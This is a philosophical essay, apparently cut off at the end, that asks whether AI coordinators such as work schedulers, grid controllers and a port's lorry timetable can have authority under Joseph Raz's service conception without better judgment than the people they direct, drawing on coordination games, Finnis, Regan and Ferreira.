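# The authority of AI systems that coordinate people without knowing better than they do

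## Coordination problems and Raz's account of authority

In legal and political philosophy, authority is the standing to tell other people what to do in a way that gives them a reason to do it. Philosophers have written about it mostly in connection with the state, and they often ask why anyone should act on someone else's judgment instead of their own. One answer is that the other person knows better, as a harbour pilot knows where the rocks are. Another, which doesn't depend on expertise, is that people sometimes need a common plan more than they need any particular plan, and somebody has to pick one.

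Computer systems now do much of that picking. Work schedulers assign shifts and tasks. Allocators pair drivers with passengers, or patients with beds. Market mechanisms take in bids and return a price and a list of who gets what. Traffic controllers time signals and propose routes, and grid controllers match electricity supply to demand by instructing power stations, and sometimes household equipment, to turn up or down. Some of these systems follow a fixed rule that would fit on a page, as when a traffic light runs on a timer or an auction goes to the highest bidder. Others use models trained on past data, and nobody could write out their rules in full. A coordinator is any person, body or machine whose output tells several people which arrangement to follow. A directive is an output that tells someone what to do, rather than only reporting facts.

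Can an AI system that coordinates people have authority over them if it is no better than they are at judging what they ought to do? Game theory gives an exact account of coordination. The account of authority discussed here is that of Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal philosopher. In *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy, Finnis ranks him as the outstanding investigator of his half-century into how law gives people reasons to act.

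### When people need to match

In a coordination problem, several people each do best by matching or fitting their actions to the others', and more than one arrangement would work. The standard example is two drivers approaching each other and choosing a side of the road. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
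| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers' interests do not conflict, since both want to pass safely and neither cares on which side, but they can still crash. If each tosses a coin, they match half the time, for an average of 0.5. Better knowledge of the road would not help, because A's best choice depends on B's choice, which depends on B's guess about what A will do.

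Now suppose Ana and Ben have a job that takes two people. Ana prefers to do it in the morning and Ben in the evening, but each would rather do it at the other's preferred time than not at all. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben comes in the morning | Ben comes in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes in the morning** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana comes in the evening** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Ana and Ben both want to meet, but they prefer different times. If both hold out for the time they like, they get nothing, and if both give way they also get nothing. If they choose separately and at random, with odds that neither would gain by changing, each picks their favourite time three times in four. Ben then comes in the morning a quarter of the time, so choosing the morning is worth 3 × ¼ = 0.75 to Ana. He comes in the evening three-quarters of the time, so choosing the evening is worth 1 × ¾ = 0.75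 to her. They meet in only three cases out of eight, and each averages 0.75, which is less than the 1 that either would get from the arrangement they like less.

The forum post *anchoring for coordination*, which sets out the economist Thomas Schelling's ideas on bargaining, finds the same structure wherever two sides negotiate. Both sides prefer some agreement to none, the losing side would accept a range of terms rather than walk away, and each side's willingness to concede depends on what it expects the other to concede. Coordinating can also mean doing different things. If two nurses must cover two nights between them, each does best by taking the night the other leaves free, and there are two ways to arrange that.

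The prisoner's dilemma looks similar but works differently. Suppose two fishing crews share a bay. If both hold back they get 2 each, if both overfish they get 1 each, and if only one overfishes it gets 3 while the other gets 0. Whatever the other crew does, a crew gets more by overfishing, 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. So both overfish and get 1 each, though both would rather have 2. A notice telling the crews to hold back doesn't change these payoffs. Somebody has to add a penalty, or the crews have to care about something besides the catch. For Ana and Ben, a notice alone can be enough. Once each expects the other to follow a notice to turn up in the morning, each does best by turning up then, including Ben, who wanted the evening.

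Much of what governments organise has elements of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) reports the philosopher Christopher Wellman's observation that one citizen's conduct typically has no discernible effect on whether the state can do its work. A household that ignores a request to use less electricity at the evening peak saves itself some trouble and will probably never notice a difference, so it has the same temptation as the fishing crew. A driver doesn't have that temptation, because driving on the wrong side of the road has immediate consequences.

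### Settling it with nobody in charge

People solve many coordination problems without a coordinator. Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many of them chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, as the American Economic Association recounts. In another of his puzzles, described in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, two people get a reward if they name the same positive whole number, and most people choose 1. These options are salient, meaning that they stand out as the ones everyone expects everyone else to choose. Grand Central can work as a meeting place even if it is inconvenient, because each person expects the other to think of it. Two visitors who had never heard of the station would not have that expectation. Econlib traces such expectations to shared frames of reference, such as social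 conventions and norms.

People can coordinate on an obvious option even when their interests conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a game of heads or tails in which matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, matching on tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Of 22 people in the role of A, 16 chose heads. So did 15 of the 22 in the role of B, although matching on tails would have paid them more. In a version with three players, each holding one of the letters A, B and C, all three had to write the letters in the same order to win anything. The player whose letter came first won the most, and the player whose letter came last won the least. Three-quarters of the As wrote the alphabetical order, as did five-sixths of the Bs and seven-eighths of the Cs, who stood to get least from it. The samples were small and informal, but in both games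 most of the disadvantaged players gave up the larger prize because the alphabet, or the habit of saying "heads or tails" in that order, had already made one answer the obvious one.

When a problem recurs, its solution can become a convention, a regular pattern that people follow because they expect others to, though another pattern would have served. David Lewis gave the classic analysis in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange cut off local telephone calls after three minutes. If both parties called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents came to follow a pattern in which the original caller called back. Nobody decreed it, and the reverse would have worked equally well. On Lewis's analysis, a convention lasts because people's expectations support one another. Each person conforms, expects the others to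 conform, and prefers to conform given that they will. Conventions usually start from precedent, because the solution that worked last time stands out.

Convention works only when the same problem recurs in a recognisable form, and salience works only when people share reference points. These conditions are mostly missing in a warehouse where orders change by the minute, or in a power grid after a generator has failed. People there tend to put a person or a system in charge of telling everyone what to do, which raises the question of authority.

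### What Raz means by authority

A theoretical authority is someone whose judgment gives others a reason to believe something, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. A practical authority gives people reasons for action by telling them what to do. An estimated arrival time on a dashboard could have theoretical authority at most, while a red light is meant to have practical authority. Some philosophers doubt that practical authority makes sense. Heidi Hurd, for instance, treats legal authorities as theoretical ones, which can reliably guide people to duties they already have but cannot create new ones. Raz thought that practical authority does make sense, and his theory explains when someone has it.

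Raz also distinguished de facto authority, which people accept and follow whether or not they have good reason to, from legitimate authority, whose directives they do have reason to treat as binding. An authority can be one without being the other. In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of an article he published in 2006, Raz suggested that the legitimate government of Poland in 1940 was arguably the one in exile in London, which had no power over the population. In his view, a de facto authority differs from a gang that terrorises a district because it claims a right to rule. A traffic signal makes no such claim, though the highway department that installed it may. Raz also allowed that there can be authorities that do not claim to be authorities. The absence of a claim therefore does not settle whether a machine can have authority, though it does suggest looking at the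 people who run it.

Raz's theory concerns the power to impose duties by issuing directives. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it. Most theorists agree that this duty comes from the source of the directive and does not depend on whether 55 is a good limit. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described obedience as doing what a person tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". He concluded that no rational person should ever obey in this sense, since everyone has a standing duty to decide each case on its moral merits. Raz accepted most of Wolff's description but rejected his conclusion, with three theses that together make up what he called the service conception of authority.

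Under the dependence thesis, an authority's directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Citizens already have reason to contribute a fair share to common purposes, for example, and a tax code helps them do so by fixing what the share is. Raz's account is called the service conception because it holds that an authority exists to help its subjects act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, states the thesis more demandingly, so that commands must derive from the authority's own attempt to weigh those reasons. This difference matters much more for machines than for legislatures. A traffic light on a timer does not weigh reasons, though the engineer who set the timer presumably did, so on Kirby's wording the authority would have to be the engineer, or the engineer and the light together. On either wording, the system's objective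 matters. A scheduler that minimises its owner's wage bill and gives no weight to anything the workers have reason to care about does not serve them in Raz's sense, even if it coordinates their shifts perfectly.

Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive gives a person a reason that replaces some of the considerations they would otherwise weigh, rather than one to be weighed alongside them. Raz analysed this pre-emptive reason as a reason to do what the directive requires combined with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Kirby notes that Raz later clarified that a person may also act on reasons that favour what the directive requires. For example, a driver may stop at a red light both because it is red and because a lorry is coming.

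The exclusion can be narrow. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager has authority to specify employees' duties. Her instruction excludes an employee's belief that another task would be more efficient, but not the belief that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. This is the natural model for a work scheduler, whose assignment might settle who packs which order but not whether a worker should walk under a broken shelf.

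Critics have called pre-emption irrational, arguing that it makes no sense to ignore facts about the case at hand, and that spotting the cases where a rule goes wrong takes the same deliberation the rule was meant to spare. Raz replied that people can look out for clear mistakes without otherwise reconsidering the matter. A driver can notice that a signal has been red for twenty minutes on an empty road without reassessing every junction. This reply is plausible when errors are obvious but weaker when they are not, and the errors of a learned model that balances thousands of requests may never be obvious to any one person it directs.

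Raz added an independence condition, under which it is better for people to decide some matters for themselves, such as choosing their friends, even when someone else would decide more successfully.

### A test that compares

The remaining thesis is the normal justification thesis, Raz's test for legitimate authority from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One person normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

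Raz's normal justification thesis compares how well a person does by following an authority with how well she does by judging for herself. It does not require the authority to know more than she does. Knowing better is one way an authority can meet this standard. For example, a regulator with a staff of pharmacologists will keep most people safer from bad medicines than their own research would. Solving a coordination problem is another way, and Raz called the ability to secure coordination a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities.

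Ana and Ben illustrate the coordination route. When they choose separately, they average 0.75 each. A notice naming the evening gives Ana 1 and Ben 3, and a notice naming the morning gives Ana 3 and Ben 1. Each does better by following whichever notice goes up, even the one it disfavours, provided that the other follows it too. A coin toss could decide which notice goes up. The answers to Schelling's heads-or-tails game support the same conclusion. If the players had been paired at random, the As, whom the obvious answer of heads favoured, would have averaged about $1.66. A directive to play tails, the outcome they liked less, would have paid them $2.

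Raz held that reasons are facts about what is good for people to do, and that people can be mistaken about them. A payoff table therefore represents reasons in his sense only if its numbers measure what Ana and Ben have reason to want, not merely what they happen to prefer. The figure of 0.75 also assumes that Ana and Ben cannot talk, when they could telephone each other or take turns. The test compares following the machine with what people would manage by themselves, including through conversation, salience and convention. In a country where everyone already keeps right, a machine that tells drivers to keep right improves nobody's conduct, so it gains no authority under the test.

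Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, which is why he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. If only knowledge of the streets mattered, a routing system might have authority over a visitor but none over a taxi driver who knows every back street. The driver's knowledge makes much less difference when the system's purpose is to keep the two of them from choosing the same narrow road.

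Under the normal justification thesis, it doesn't matter why people do better by following, so critics have looked for cases in which they do better for the wrong reason. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano adapted one in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would be worse at the job than anyone else they could find. By taking their orders he slows production, which is what he has most reason to do. Read literally, the thesis gives the Nazis authority over him. In Stephen Darwall's case, a client would do better financially by following her investment adviser's advice exactly, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey, and she owes the adviser no apology if she doesn't.

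Raz could answer Darwall by repeating his denial that a duty to follow an authority must come with the authority's right to demand it. He could also say that an adviser gives recommendations to people who are free not to pursue money at all. The case of George is harder to answer. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions. Nathan Adams, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, requires that an authority be trustworthy enough and that it recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. A coin or a timer cannot meet that requirement. If Adams is right, a machine that passes Raz's comparison still lacks authority unless someone behind it takes on that responsibility.

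In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) tightened his account by requiring that an authority's legitimacy be knowable to its subjects. He argued that people can reliably improve their conduct by following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about who has it. Legitimacy is knowable in this sense if an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter would reveal it. Kirby argues that requiring subjects to believe in the authority's credentials fits Raz's claim that following authority preserves a person's self-reliance, since she judges for herself whom to follow. But Kirby argues that it conflicts with Raz's view that a government may act on true ideas about the good life towards citizens who reject them. The knowability requirement is somewhat demanding for a learned model, because few drivers or warehouse workers could inspect its workings. They might still learn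 enough from its record to judge it, much as passengers judge an airline without understanding turbines.

### More data and better judgment

A coordinator lacks superior wisdom if it is no better than the people it directs at judging what they have reason to do. It may still have far more data and compute faster. A grid controller, for example, has readings from thousands of points on the network, which no household could collect, but a household can judge just as well how much a warm living room matters to the people in it.

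If everybody had the coordinator's data, an advantage in information would disappear, but an advantage in judgment would not. When a navigation system sends a driver round a closed bridge, its advantage is information about the closure, and with that information she would have chosen the same detour herself. When a hospital's software assigns a nurse fewer night shifts than she asked for, on the ground that nights are bad for her and she underrates the harm, she may read every study in its database and still think the extra pay is worth it to her family. Whoever is responsible for that assignment is claiming better judgment about her reasons, which is superior wisdom in the sense that matters here. If a thousand drivers can take either of two equally good roads, each of which will jam if most of them choose it, complete traffic data will not solve their problem, because the data do not include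 what the others are about to do. A directive that divides the drivers between the roads helps them all, and whoever issues it need not know anything about their reasons that they do not know themselves.

Real systems usually combine coordination with expertise. The software that splits the drivers between two roads also has sensors, and its forecasts of congestion may be better than anyone's guess. To that extent it is a candidate for theoretical authority about traffic, alongside whatever practical authority it has as a coordinator. Raz's remarks on coordination combine the two as well, since he credited public institutions with, among other things, better judgment about when there is enough reason to coordinate at all.

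A controller that divides traffic between two roads doesn't have to understand drivers' lives better than they do, but it still relies on some judgment about them. If one road is slower than the other, the controller needs a rule for whose delay counts and for how much. If the rule is fixed, such as first come, first served, an engineer or an official chose it, and anyone can read it and complain. If the controller is a learned model, the weighting comes from the training data and the objective that the developers set, and the developers may not be able to state it.

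## The case that a coordinator can have authority without better judgment

Raz did not always think that solving a coordination problem could give anyone authority. In *The Authority of Law* (1979) he argued that people have no moral obligation to obey the law as such, even in a good society with a just legal system. He granted that everyone has moral reason to join certain common efforts, such as keeping a river clean, and that law helps by making public what the effort is and what each person has to contribute. If enough people refrain from polluting the river, it stays clean and each of them has a moral reason to do their part, but one person's restraint achieves nothing if hardly anyone else refrains.

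Raz held that this moral reason comes "entirely from the factual existence of the social practice of cooperation". In his view, it makes no difference whether the practice began with a statute, with enthusiasts who persuaded their neighbours, or on its own. Suppose the lorry drivers who use a port all keep to a timetable of arrivals. On this view, each driver has reason to keep to it because the others do, whether a computer or a person drew it up. If the port switched the computer off and the drivers still kept to the timetable, their reasons would stay the same.

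### The farmer who disagrees

Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, quotes Raz's passage to attack it. If people are morally obliged to pursue a goal, and law is a means to it, they are obliged to use that means unless another would serve at least as well. Raz thought that campaigns and spontaneous habits would serve as well. Finnis replies with the case of a farmer on the riverbank who thinks the whole anti-pollution policy is a mistake, perhaps because disposing of waste elsewhere will cost too much while exporters are struggling against foreign firms that have no such rules. A campaign gives this farmer no sufficient reason to stop polluting, because he would bear a loss for something he doesn't consider much of a benefit. If his neighbours begin to keep the river clean of their own accord, he can think that they are misguided too.

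A law changes the farmer's position. He already relies on the law to stop people burning down his buildings and to make his customers pay, and taxes fund the price supports for his produce. He thinks that votes by elected representatives are a fair way to settle national questions, and when his own side wins he expects the losers to obey. So he ought to obey when he loses, even if he could get away with dumping his waste and still believes that the law is bad for him and for the country. Finnis calls the law a seamless web because its subjects may not obey only the parts they like.

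This argument does not assume that the legislators are wiser than the farmer. Finnis lists four things a community could do with its river: keep the water pure, let everyone use it as a free sewer, allow unlimited dumping for a fee, or allow limited dumping under supervision. Each has real benefits, and he thinks most such choices have no uniquely correct answer. If a quarter of the population favours each scheme and acts on that preference, no scheme will deliver much. Finnis sees only two ways to solve this, unanimity or authority. Since people disagree about the schemes, they have to agree to treat one selection as settled, and keep doing so for as long as the scheme runs.

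Raz had a similar idea about how judges reason. In a passage from the early 1990s that Finnis quotes in his memoir, Raz wrote that legal doctrine should always give way to moral considerations when the two conflict, but that doctrine has a role when "natural reason runs out". Finnis takes this to mean that reason has identified several good options and none is better than the others. In such cases, a wiser person couldn't find a better option, but somebody still has to choose.

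Finnis argues that people should accept the law's choice because of what he calls its general salience. The law is one public place to look for the answer to every problem of this kind. It can produce answers quickly and clearly, applies them generally, and imposes them on free riders through procedures that limit arbitrariness and self-interest.

Finnis uses "coordination problem" more widely than game theorists do. He includes any situation in which many people could gain significantly by acting together, could not get those gains otherwise, and need to choose a pattern they will follow. This covers a farmer who would rather dump his waste whatever the others do, and who is therefore like the fishing crews, who each gain by overfishing, and unlike Ana and Ben, who only disagree about when to meet. Finnis chose the wider sense deliberately. He points out that once drivers have settled on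 a side of the road, nobody has a motive to deviate, so the narrow game cannot explain why anyone would need a duty to comply. He bases that duty on fairness.

Fairness gives the dissenting farmer a reason to comply, but it makes Finnis's argument hard to apply to a machine. A port's scheduling program settles only one kind of question, so a driver with a bad slot can't tell herself that the program also protects her house and enforces her contracts, as the law does. She might accept the slot because bad slots even out over a year, but only if they do and she can check. Finnis concludes that nothing except a legal order can promise a fair way of relating burdens to benefits across so many people and so much time. On his view, a scheduler's authority over a dissenter would presumably have to come from the law behind it.

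### Recognising the problem together

By 1986, in *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz had made room for coordination in his account of authority, so that a directive which solves a coordination problem could now bind the people it helps. He never took back his 1979 denial that everyone is obliged to obey the law merely because it is law. The normal justification thesis creates no such general obligation, because it applies person by person. When an interviewer asked him in 2014 whether he had changed his mind about anything fundamental, he replied, in a passage Finnis reproduces, that he was not terribly interested in the question, and that he was sometimes surprised to find he had sounded definite where he remembered feeling tentative.

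In "Facing Up", a 1989 reply to critics including Donald Regan and Leslie Green, Raz added the more substantial point that recognising a coordination problem is itself a coordination problem. Regan (1990) reports and accepts this point in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*. Game theorists normally assume that everyone in a coordination problem knows the situation, wants to coordinate, and knows that the others know and want the same. In ordinary life, each person first has to identify the others involved and know that they have done likewise. Raz suggested that a central part of what governments contribute is helping people solve this earlier problem.

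Suppose six households share a water pump that cuts out whenever two of them run washing machines in the same hour. Every household knows this, but none knows whether the others do. Each suspects that any hour it picks will clash with someone who isn't trying to avoid clashes, so each washes whenever it likes. Then a resident pins a rota to the front door. It contains nothing new about the pump, but every household can see it and knows the others must have seen it too, so each can now expect the others to keep to their hours. The rota can do this even if the resident who wrote it knows no more than anyone else about pumps or laundry.

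Regan had run into the same difficulty in his own work. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) sets out a procedure for people who want to cooperate for the general good, and he later blamed the procedure's "repellent complexity" entirely on their need to identify one another. He thought Raz was "absolutely right" about this function of government, but denied that it makes a directive a reason in its own right.

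Sometimes the people involved do not know that they share a problem. A haulier whose lorries wait two hours at a port may blame slow cranes, when the cause is that forty other firms send their lorries at the same time. Software that reads the gate records can detect the pattern because it has more data than the haulier, even if its judgment is no better.

Raz's addition also bears on whether a coordinator needs followers before it can have authority. His example of the Polish government in exile suggests that an authority does not need them. But in a footnote to that example in his 2006 article, Raz added that the government's legitimacy did depend on the fact that most Poles and some other countries recognised it. In other circumstances, he wrote, legitimacy may depend on a government's prospects of gaining effective control. He had already conceded more about coordination. According to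 Regan, he accepted in "Facing Up" that individuals are justified in ignoring a government's attempt to start a coordinating practice if the practice does not catch on.

Coordination helps people only when enough of them take part. A doctor can be right about one patient even if all her other patients ignore her, but a rota that only one household follows is no use to that household. So a scheduler has no authority on this basis on the day it launches, however well designed it is. It gains some when enough people expect enough others to use it.

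### A device that knows nothing

A game theory example is a purer case than the rota because its coordinator has no mind. Two workshops share a power line. Each can run its machines at half or full power, but if both choose full power, the breaker trips and neither gets any work done. In each pair of payoffs, Workshop A's is listed first.

| | B runs at half | B runs at full |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs at half** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
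| **A runs at full** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The workshops have two stable arrangements. In each, one workshop runs at full and the other at half, and each workshop prefers to be the one at full. Both running at half would give them the largest total, but it isn't stable, because either could then get 7 instead of 6 by switching to full.

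If they choose separately and at random, with odds that neither would gain by changing, each runs at half power two times in three. Against a neighbour who does this, half power is worth an average of 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 4.67, and full power is worth the same, 7 × ⅔ = 4.67. Both choose full power and trip the breaker one time in nine.

Now consider a box with three cards, which read "both at half", "A at half, B at full", and "A at full, B at half". Each morning a machine draws a card at random and tells each workshop only its own setting. Suppose each workshop expects the other to comply.

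If A receives "full", it can infer that B received "half", because no card has both at full. Complying gives A 7, and switching to half would give it 6. If A receives "half", B is equally likely to be running at half or at full. Complying gives A (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 on average, and switching to full would give it (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5. So A does best to comply in both cases, and by symmetry so does B. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a device recommends an action to each player and each does best to comply if the others do. Over many mornings each workshop averages (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5, compared with 4.67 when they choose separately, and the breaker never trips.

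A box of cards has no judgment, but the person who filled it needed some. If she adds a second "both at half" card, the average rises to 5.25, and a workshop that receives "half" is indifferent between complying and switching. If she adds a third, a workshop that receives "half" does better by switching to full, because it can be three-quarters sure that its neighbour is also at half and so expects 5.25 from switching and 5 from complying. If she leaves out the "both at half" card, the machine in effect tosses a coin over who gets full power. It still prevents every clash, but each workshop averages only 4.5, which is less than the 4.67 they get with no machine. A coordinator can therefore solve the matching problem perfectly and still fail Raz's comparison. Its designer has to know roughly what the outcomes are worth to the people it directs, but she can learn that by asking them.

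The device also depends on neither workshop seeing the whole card. If both could read it, they would know when it had put them both at half, and both would switch to full and trip the breaker. Secrecy of this kind would be grounds for suspicion in an expert, but here it makes complying worthwhile.

The arithmetic assumes that each workshop expects the other to comply, and real people may not expect that. It also shows only that complying benefits each workshop, while Raz's theory concerns binding directives.

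### The argument for a scheduler

Suppose that a learned model now assigns each lorry at the port an arrival time. The points above combine into the following argument for the model's authority.

1. The drivers face a coordination problem. Each does best by arriving when the others don't, and many different timetables would spare them the queue.
2. They cannot solve it as well by themselves. Ships run late and orders change by the hour, so habit gives little guidance, and hundreds of drivers from rival firms cannot telephone one another every morning.
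3. The scheduler's timetable solves it, and enough drivers follow the timetable for each to expect that the others will.
4. A driver who follows it complies better with reasons she already has, such as getting home on time and not holding other people up, than she would by choosing her own hour.
5. The timetable works only if drivers treat their slots as settling when to arrive. If each of them reconsidered the matter every morning, nobody could rely on anybody else's slot.
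6. Drivers can establish all this with an amount of effort that suits what is at stake.

If all six premises hold, the scheduler satisfies Raz's normal justification thesis and the knowability condition he added in 2006, so it has authority over the drivers about when to arrive. None of the premises requires it to have better judgment than the drivers about their lives. Good forecasts improve the timetable, but a cruder timetable would support the same argument as long as it worked better than the queue.

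*Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality (2019)* objects that the need to solve coordination problems, in the wide sense, does not imply a need for legitimate authority of Raz's kind. That seems right, but the argument above depends on the scheduler doing better than the alternatives the drivers actually have, not on such a need. If they had a good alternative, such as higher charges at busy hours, the premise that they cannot manage as well by themselves would be in doubt.

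Following the scheduler can also fail to serve a particular driver's own reasons. A driver who has to collect a child at four o'clock may do worse with a slot at half past three than by taking her chances in the queue. Raz's theory can accommodate this, because it allows the scheduler to have authority over most drivers but not over her.

The weakest premise is that drivers can know whether the other premises hold. A driver sees only her own slot and wait. Suppose drivers used to wait 90 minutes on average, and the scheduler could cut everyone's wait to 30. Instead, it gives the terminal owner's lorries a wait of 10 minutes and all others a wait of 50. If the owner has half the lorries, the average is still 30. A driver of one of the other lorries now waits 50 minutes instead of 90, so she does better by following the scheduler than by judging for herself, and the scheduler passes the test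 in Raz's normal justification thesis. But Raz also held that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the people they direct, and the owner's convenience is hardly one of her reasons. She cannot tell this scheduler from an honest one at a busier port.

Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, objects to the condition itself, arguing among other things that passing the normal justification thesis gives people reason to believe only that they may act as if they were dealing with a legitimate authority. That describes the driver fairly well. A run of short waits justifies her in acting as if the scheduler had authority, but it doesn't settle whether the scheduler has any. Raz himself wrote that there can be reasons, even moral ones, to obey the law of a country whose authorities are not legitimate, and that people often cite stability as one. So the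 driver might be right to keep to her slot even at a port where the scheduler had no authority over anyone.

### Guidance that nobody can inspect

The best defence of the weak premise comes from *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira's paper about algorithms in general. Ferreira starts from the worry that people lose control over their actions when they follow systems they cannot understand. He is concerned with models that weigh so many factors, sometimes billions, that no human could trace why they gave a particular answer. He sets aside systems that are obscure because a company or a government hides how they work, which he regards as a political problem.

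Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, in which you follow guidance and understand what justifies it, from mere conformity, in which you know only what to do. A child can avoid a hot stove because she understands burns, or because her parents told her not to touch it, and either way she doesn't get burnt. Ferreira calls the parents' word an alternative method because it leads to the same end without explaining why that end matters. His main example with an algorithm is a bank manager who uses a model trained on past loans to sort business loan applications. Nobody at the bank can explain a particular verdict, but if the model sorts correctly often enough, banks and businesses can carry on lending and borrowing.

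This kind of reliance is common. Patients follow doctors without having their training, and one court sometimes accepts another's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it lets people achieve more than they could by reasoning everything out alone. He also argues that insisting on understanding would harm other people. Many practices survive only if enough people take part, and too few would if everyone had to understand the practice first. At the port, a driver who ignores her slot because she can't see the reason for it arrives during another driver's slot.

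Ferreira's argument applies only if the end is worthwhile and the method reaches it systematically, not by luck, and without undermining it in some other way. Mere conformity is also no use where the aim is understanding, as in education. He thinks people can judge a process only by its outcomes when nobody can inspect its reasoning. He assumes for the sake of argument that the process succeeds, so he gives a driver a way to judge her scheduler but no evidence of how well it performs.

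In one respect, a coordinator is easier to judge by outcomes than an expert is. The parents and the loan model are useful because they track something the follower does not, so the follower needs a long record to know whether to trust them. A timetable is useful mainly because it keeps lorries from colliding at the gate, and a driver can see that the morning she arrives. Outcomes tell her much less about whether the scheduler shares the good slots fairly, because she sees only her own. The port could fix this by publishing waiting times for each firm at each hour, without explaining the model. If it refuses, it is hiding something people could understand, and Ferreira's defence does not cover that.

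People who merely conform are also bad at noticing when conditions have changed. Ferreira's example is software for diagnosing skin cancer that learned to associate cancer with rulers, because photographs of cancerous lesions more often include one. A scheduler could make a similar mistake. If small firms used to take the night slots because larger firms had claimed the day, a model trained on old gate records might keep sending small firms at night. The gate would stay clear, and a small haulier would have no obvious sign that the schedule was repeating an old disadvantage.

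Ferreira replies to such worries partly by arguing that people who lack the understanding to do better would also fail without the flawed process, and that a flawed process can at least be reformed. This is less convincing for drivers than for patients. Drivers could manage before the scheduler arrived, even if that meant a long queue, and Raz's test depends on how well they managed.

Ferreira does not treat the machine as a partner. He writes that a person who says "I will go along with what the machine recommends" has no more made a joint commitment with it than a person who plans to garden if the sun is out has made one with the weather. The machine's designers chose its training data, its objective and its job, and he holds that people can call both the designers and the organisations that use it to account for those choices. A driver who keeps to her slot relies on the other drivers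 to keep to theirs, and if she wants to know why hers is always at four in the morning, she has to ask the port.

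## The case that a coordinator only makes one option stand out

The argument for the port scheduler's authority assumes that drivers must treat their slots as settling when to arrive, but there is a simpler explanation of why they keep to them. When the timetable comes out, each driver can expect the others to turn up in their slots, so she does best to turn up in hers. A driver with a four o'clock slot has a good reason to arrive then, because the gate will be clear at four and busy at five. The scheduler has given her this reason by changing what she expects of other people, without putting her under any duty to obey.

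Unlike a weather forecast, a timetable helps bring about what it predicts, because drivers read it and produce the arrivals it lists. But the clock at Grand Central would also have brought Schelling's students together, and nobody thinks it had authority over them. On the simpler account, a coordinator likewise only makes one option stand out, for people who have no such landmark. This account also fits the two workshops that drew cards every morning, since each complied because it was better off doing so.

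### Matching and duty

Legal philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, mostly with legislatures in mind. Gans (1981), in *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function*, held that a theory of law has to explain why people regard legal rules as binding. The usual explanations appealed to morality or punishment, or treated "legal duty" as a technical term meaning only what the law requires. Gans looked instead at how law helps people coordinate, and Kyritsis (2008), in *What Is Good About Legal Conventionalism?*, lists him among the theorists attracted to the coordination model. Gans did not think he was dealing with a pure coordination problem, and he drew attention to thresholds, the levels of participation that some schemes must reach before they achieve anything.

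In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit analysed coordination problems separately from prisoner's dilemmas, which need some stabilising device. One of her coordination norms was the rule about what to wear to a social occasion. If everyone dresses alike, nobody is embarrassed, and she thought that matching was an end in itself there. Gans objected that people dress alike for an easily identified goal, which is to avoid embarrassment. In *Is Law a Co-ordinative Authority?* (1981), she agreed that people usually coordinate for the sake of something further, but answered that avoiding embarrassment "may be a noble purpose, but it is not a cooperative goal".

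This dispute over clothes bears on when coordination could support a duty. A host who writes "black tie" on an invitation lets each guest know what the others will wear, and each guest then dresses up to avoid embarrassment. A guest who comes in jeans may feel foolish, but she has hardly failed in a duty to the other guests. Farmers who keep a river clean, by contrast, have a cooperative goal, and a farmer who dumps his waste spoils what the others have worked for. The lorry driver falls between these cases. She mostly wants to avoid a wait, as the guest wants to avoid embarrassment, but if she arrives in someone else's slot, she makes that person wait too.

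Conventionalism, the family of theories that derive authority from convention, also faces a dilemma about coordination. As Finnis pointed out, people who already want to conform don't need a duty to do so. If they would rather not conform, like a household that gains by ignoring a request to save electricity, the convention no longer supports itself, and the duty must come from something else.

Leslie Green, one of conventionalism's main critics, took up the subject in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983). Raz answered Green's *Law, Legitimacy, and Consent* (1989), among other papers, in "Facing Up". In *The Authority of the State*, Green concludes that conventionalism fails and that only the consent of the governed can justify the authority states claim. He still rejects philosophical anarchism and defends civility, a willingness to tolerate some imperfection in institutions.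 If the same reasoning applies to the port, a driver has a duty to keep to her slot only if she agreed to, perhaps by signing the port's terms of access. Without an agreement, civility might still lead her to put up with an awkward slot.

Some experimental evidence supports the view that a rule can work by making one outcome stand out. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler tested this in two experiments that held sanctions and the rule's legitimacy constant. In the first, participants faced a property dispute covered by a mandatory legal rule. The rule affected compliance only when the dispute had an element of coordination. If participants had taken the rule as binding in itself, it would presumably have affected compliance without that element too. This laboratory result leaves open what they ought to have done.

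### Regan's argument

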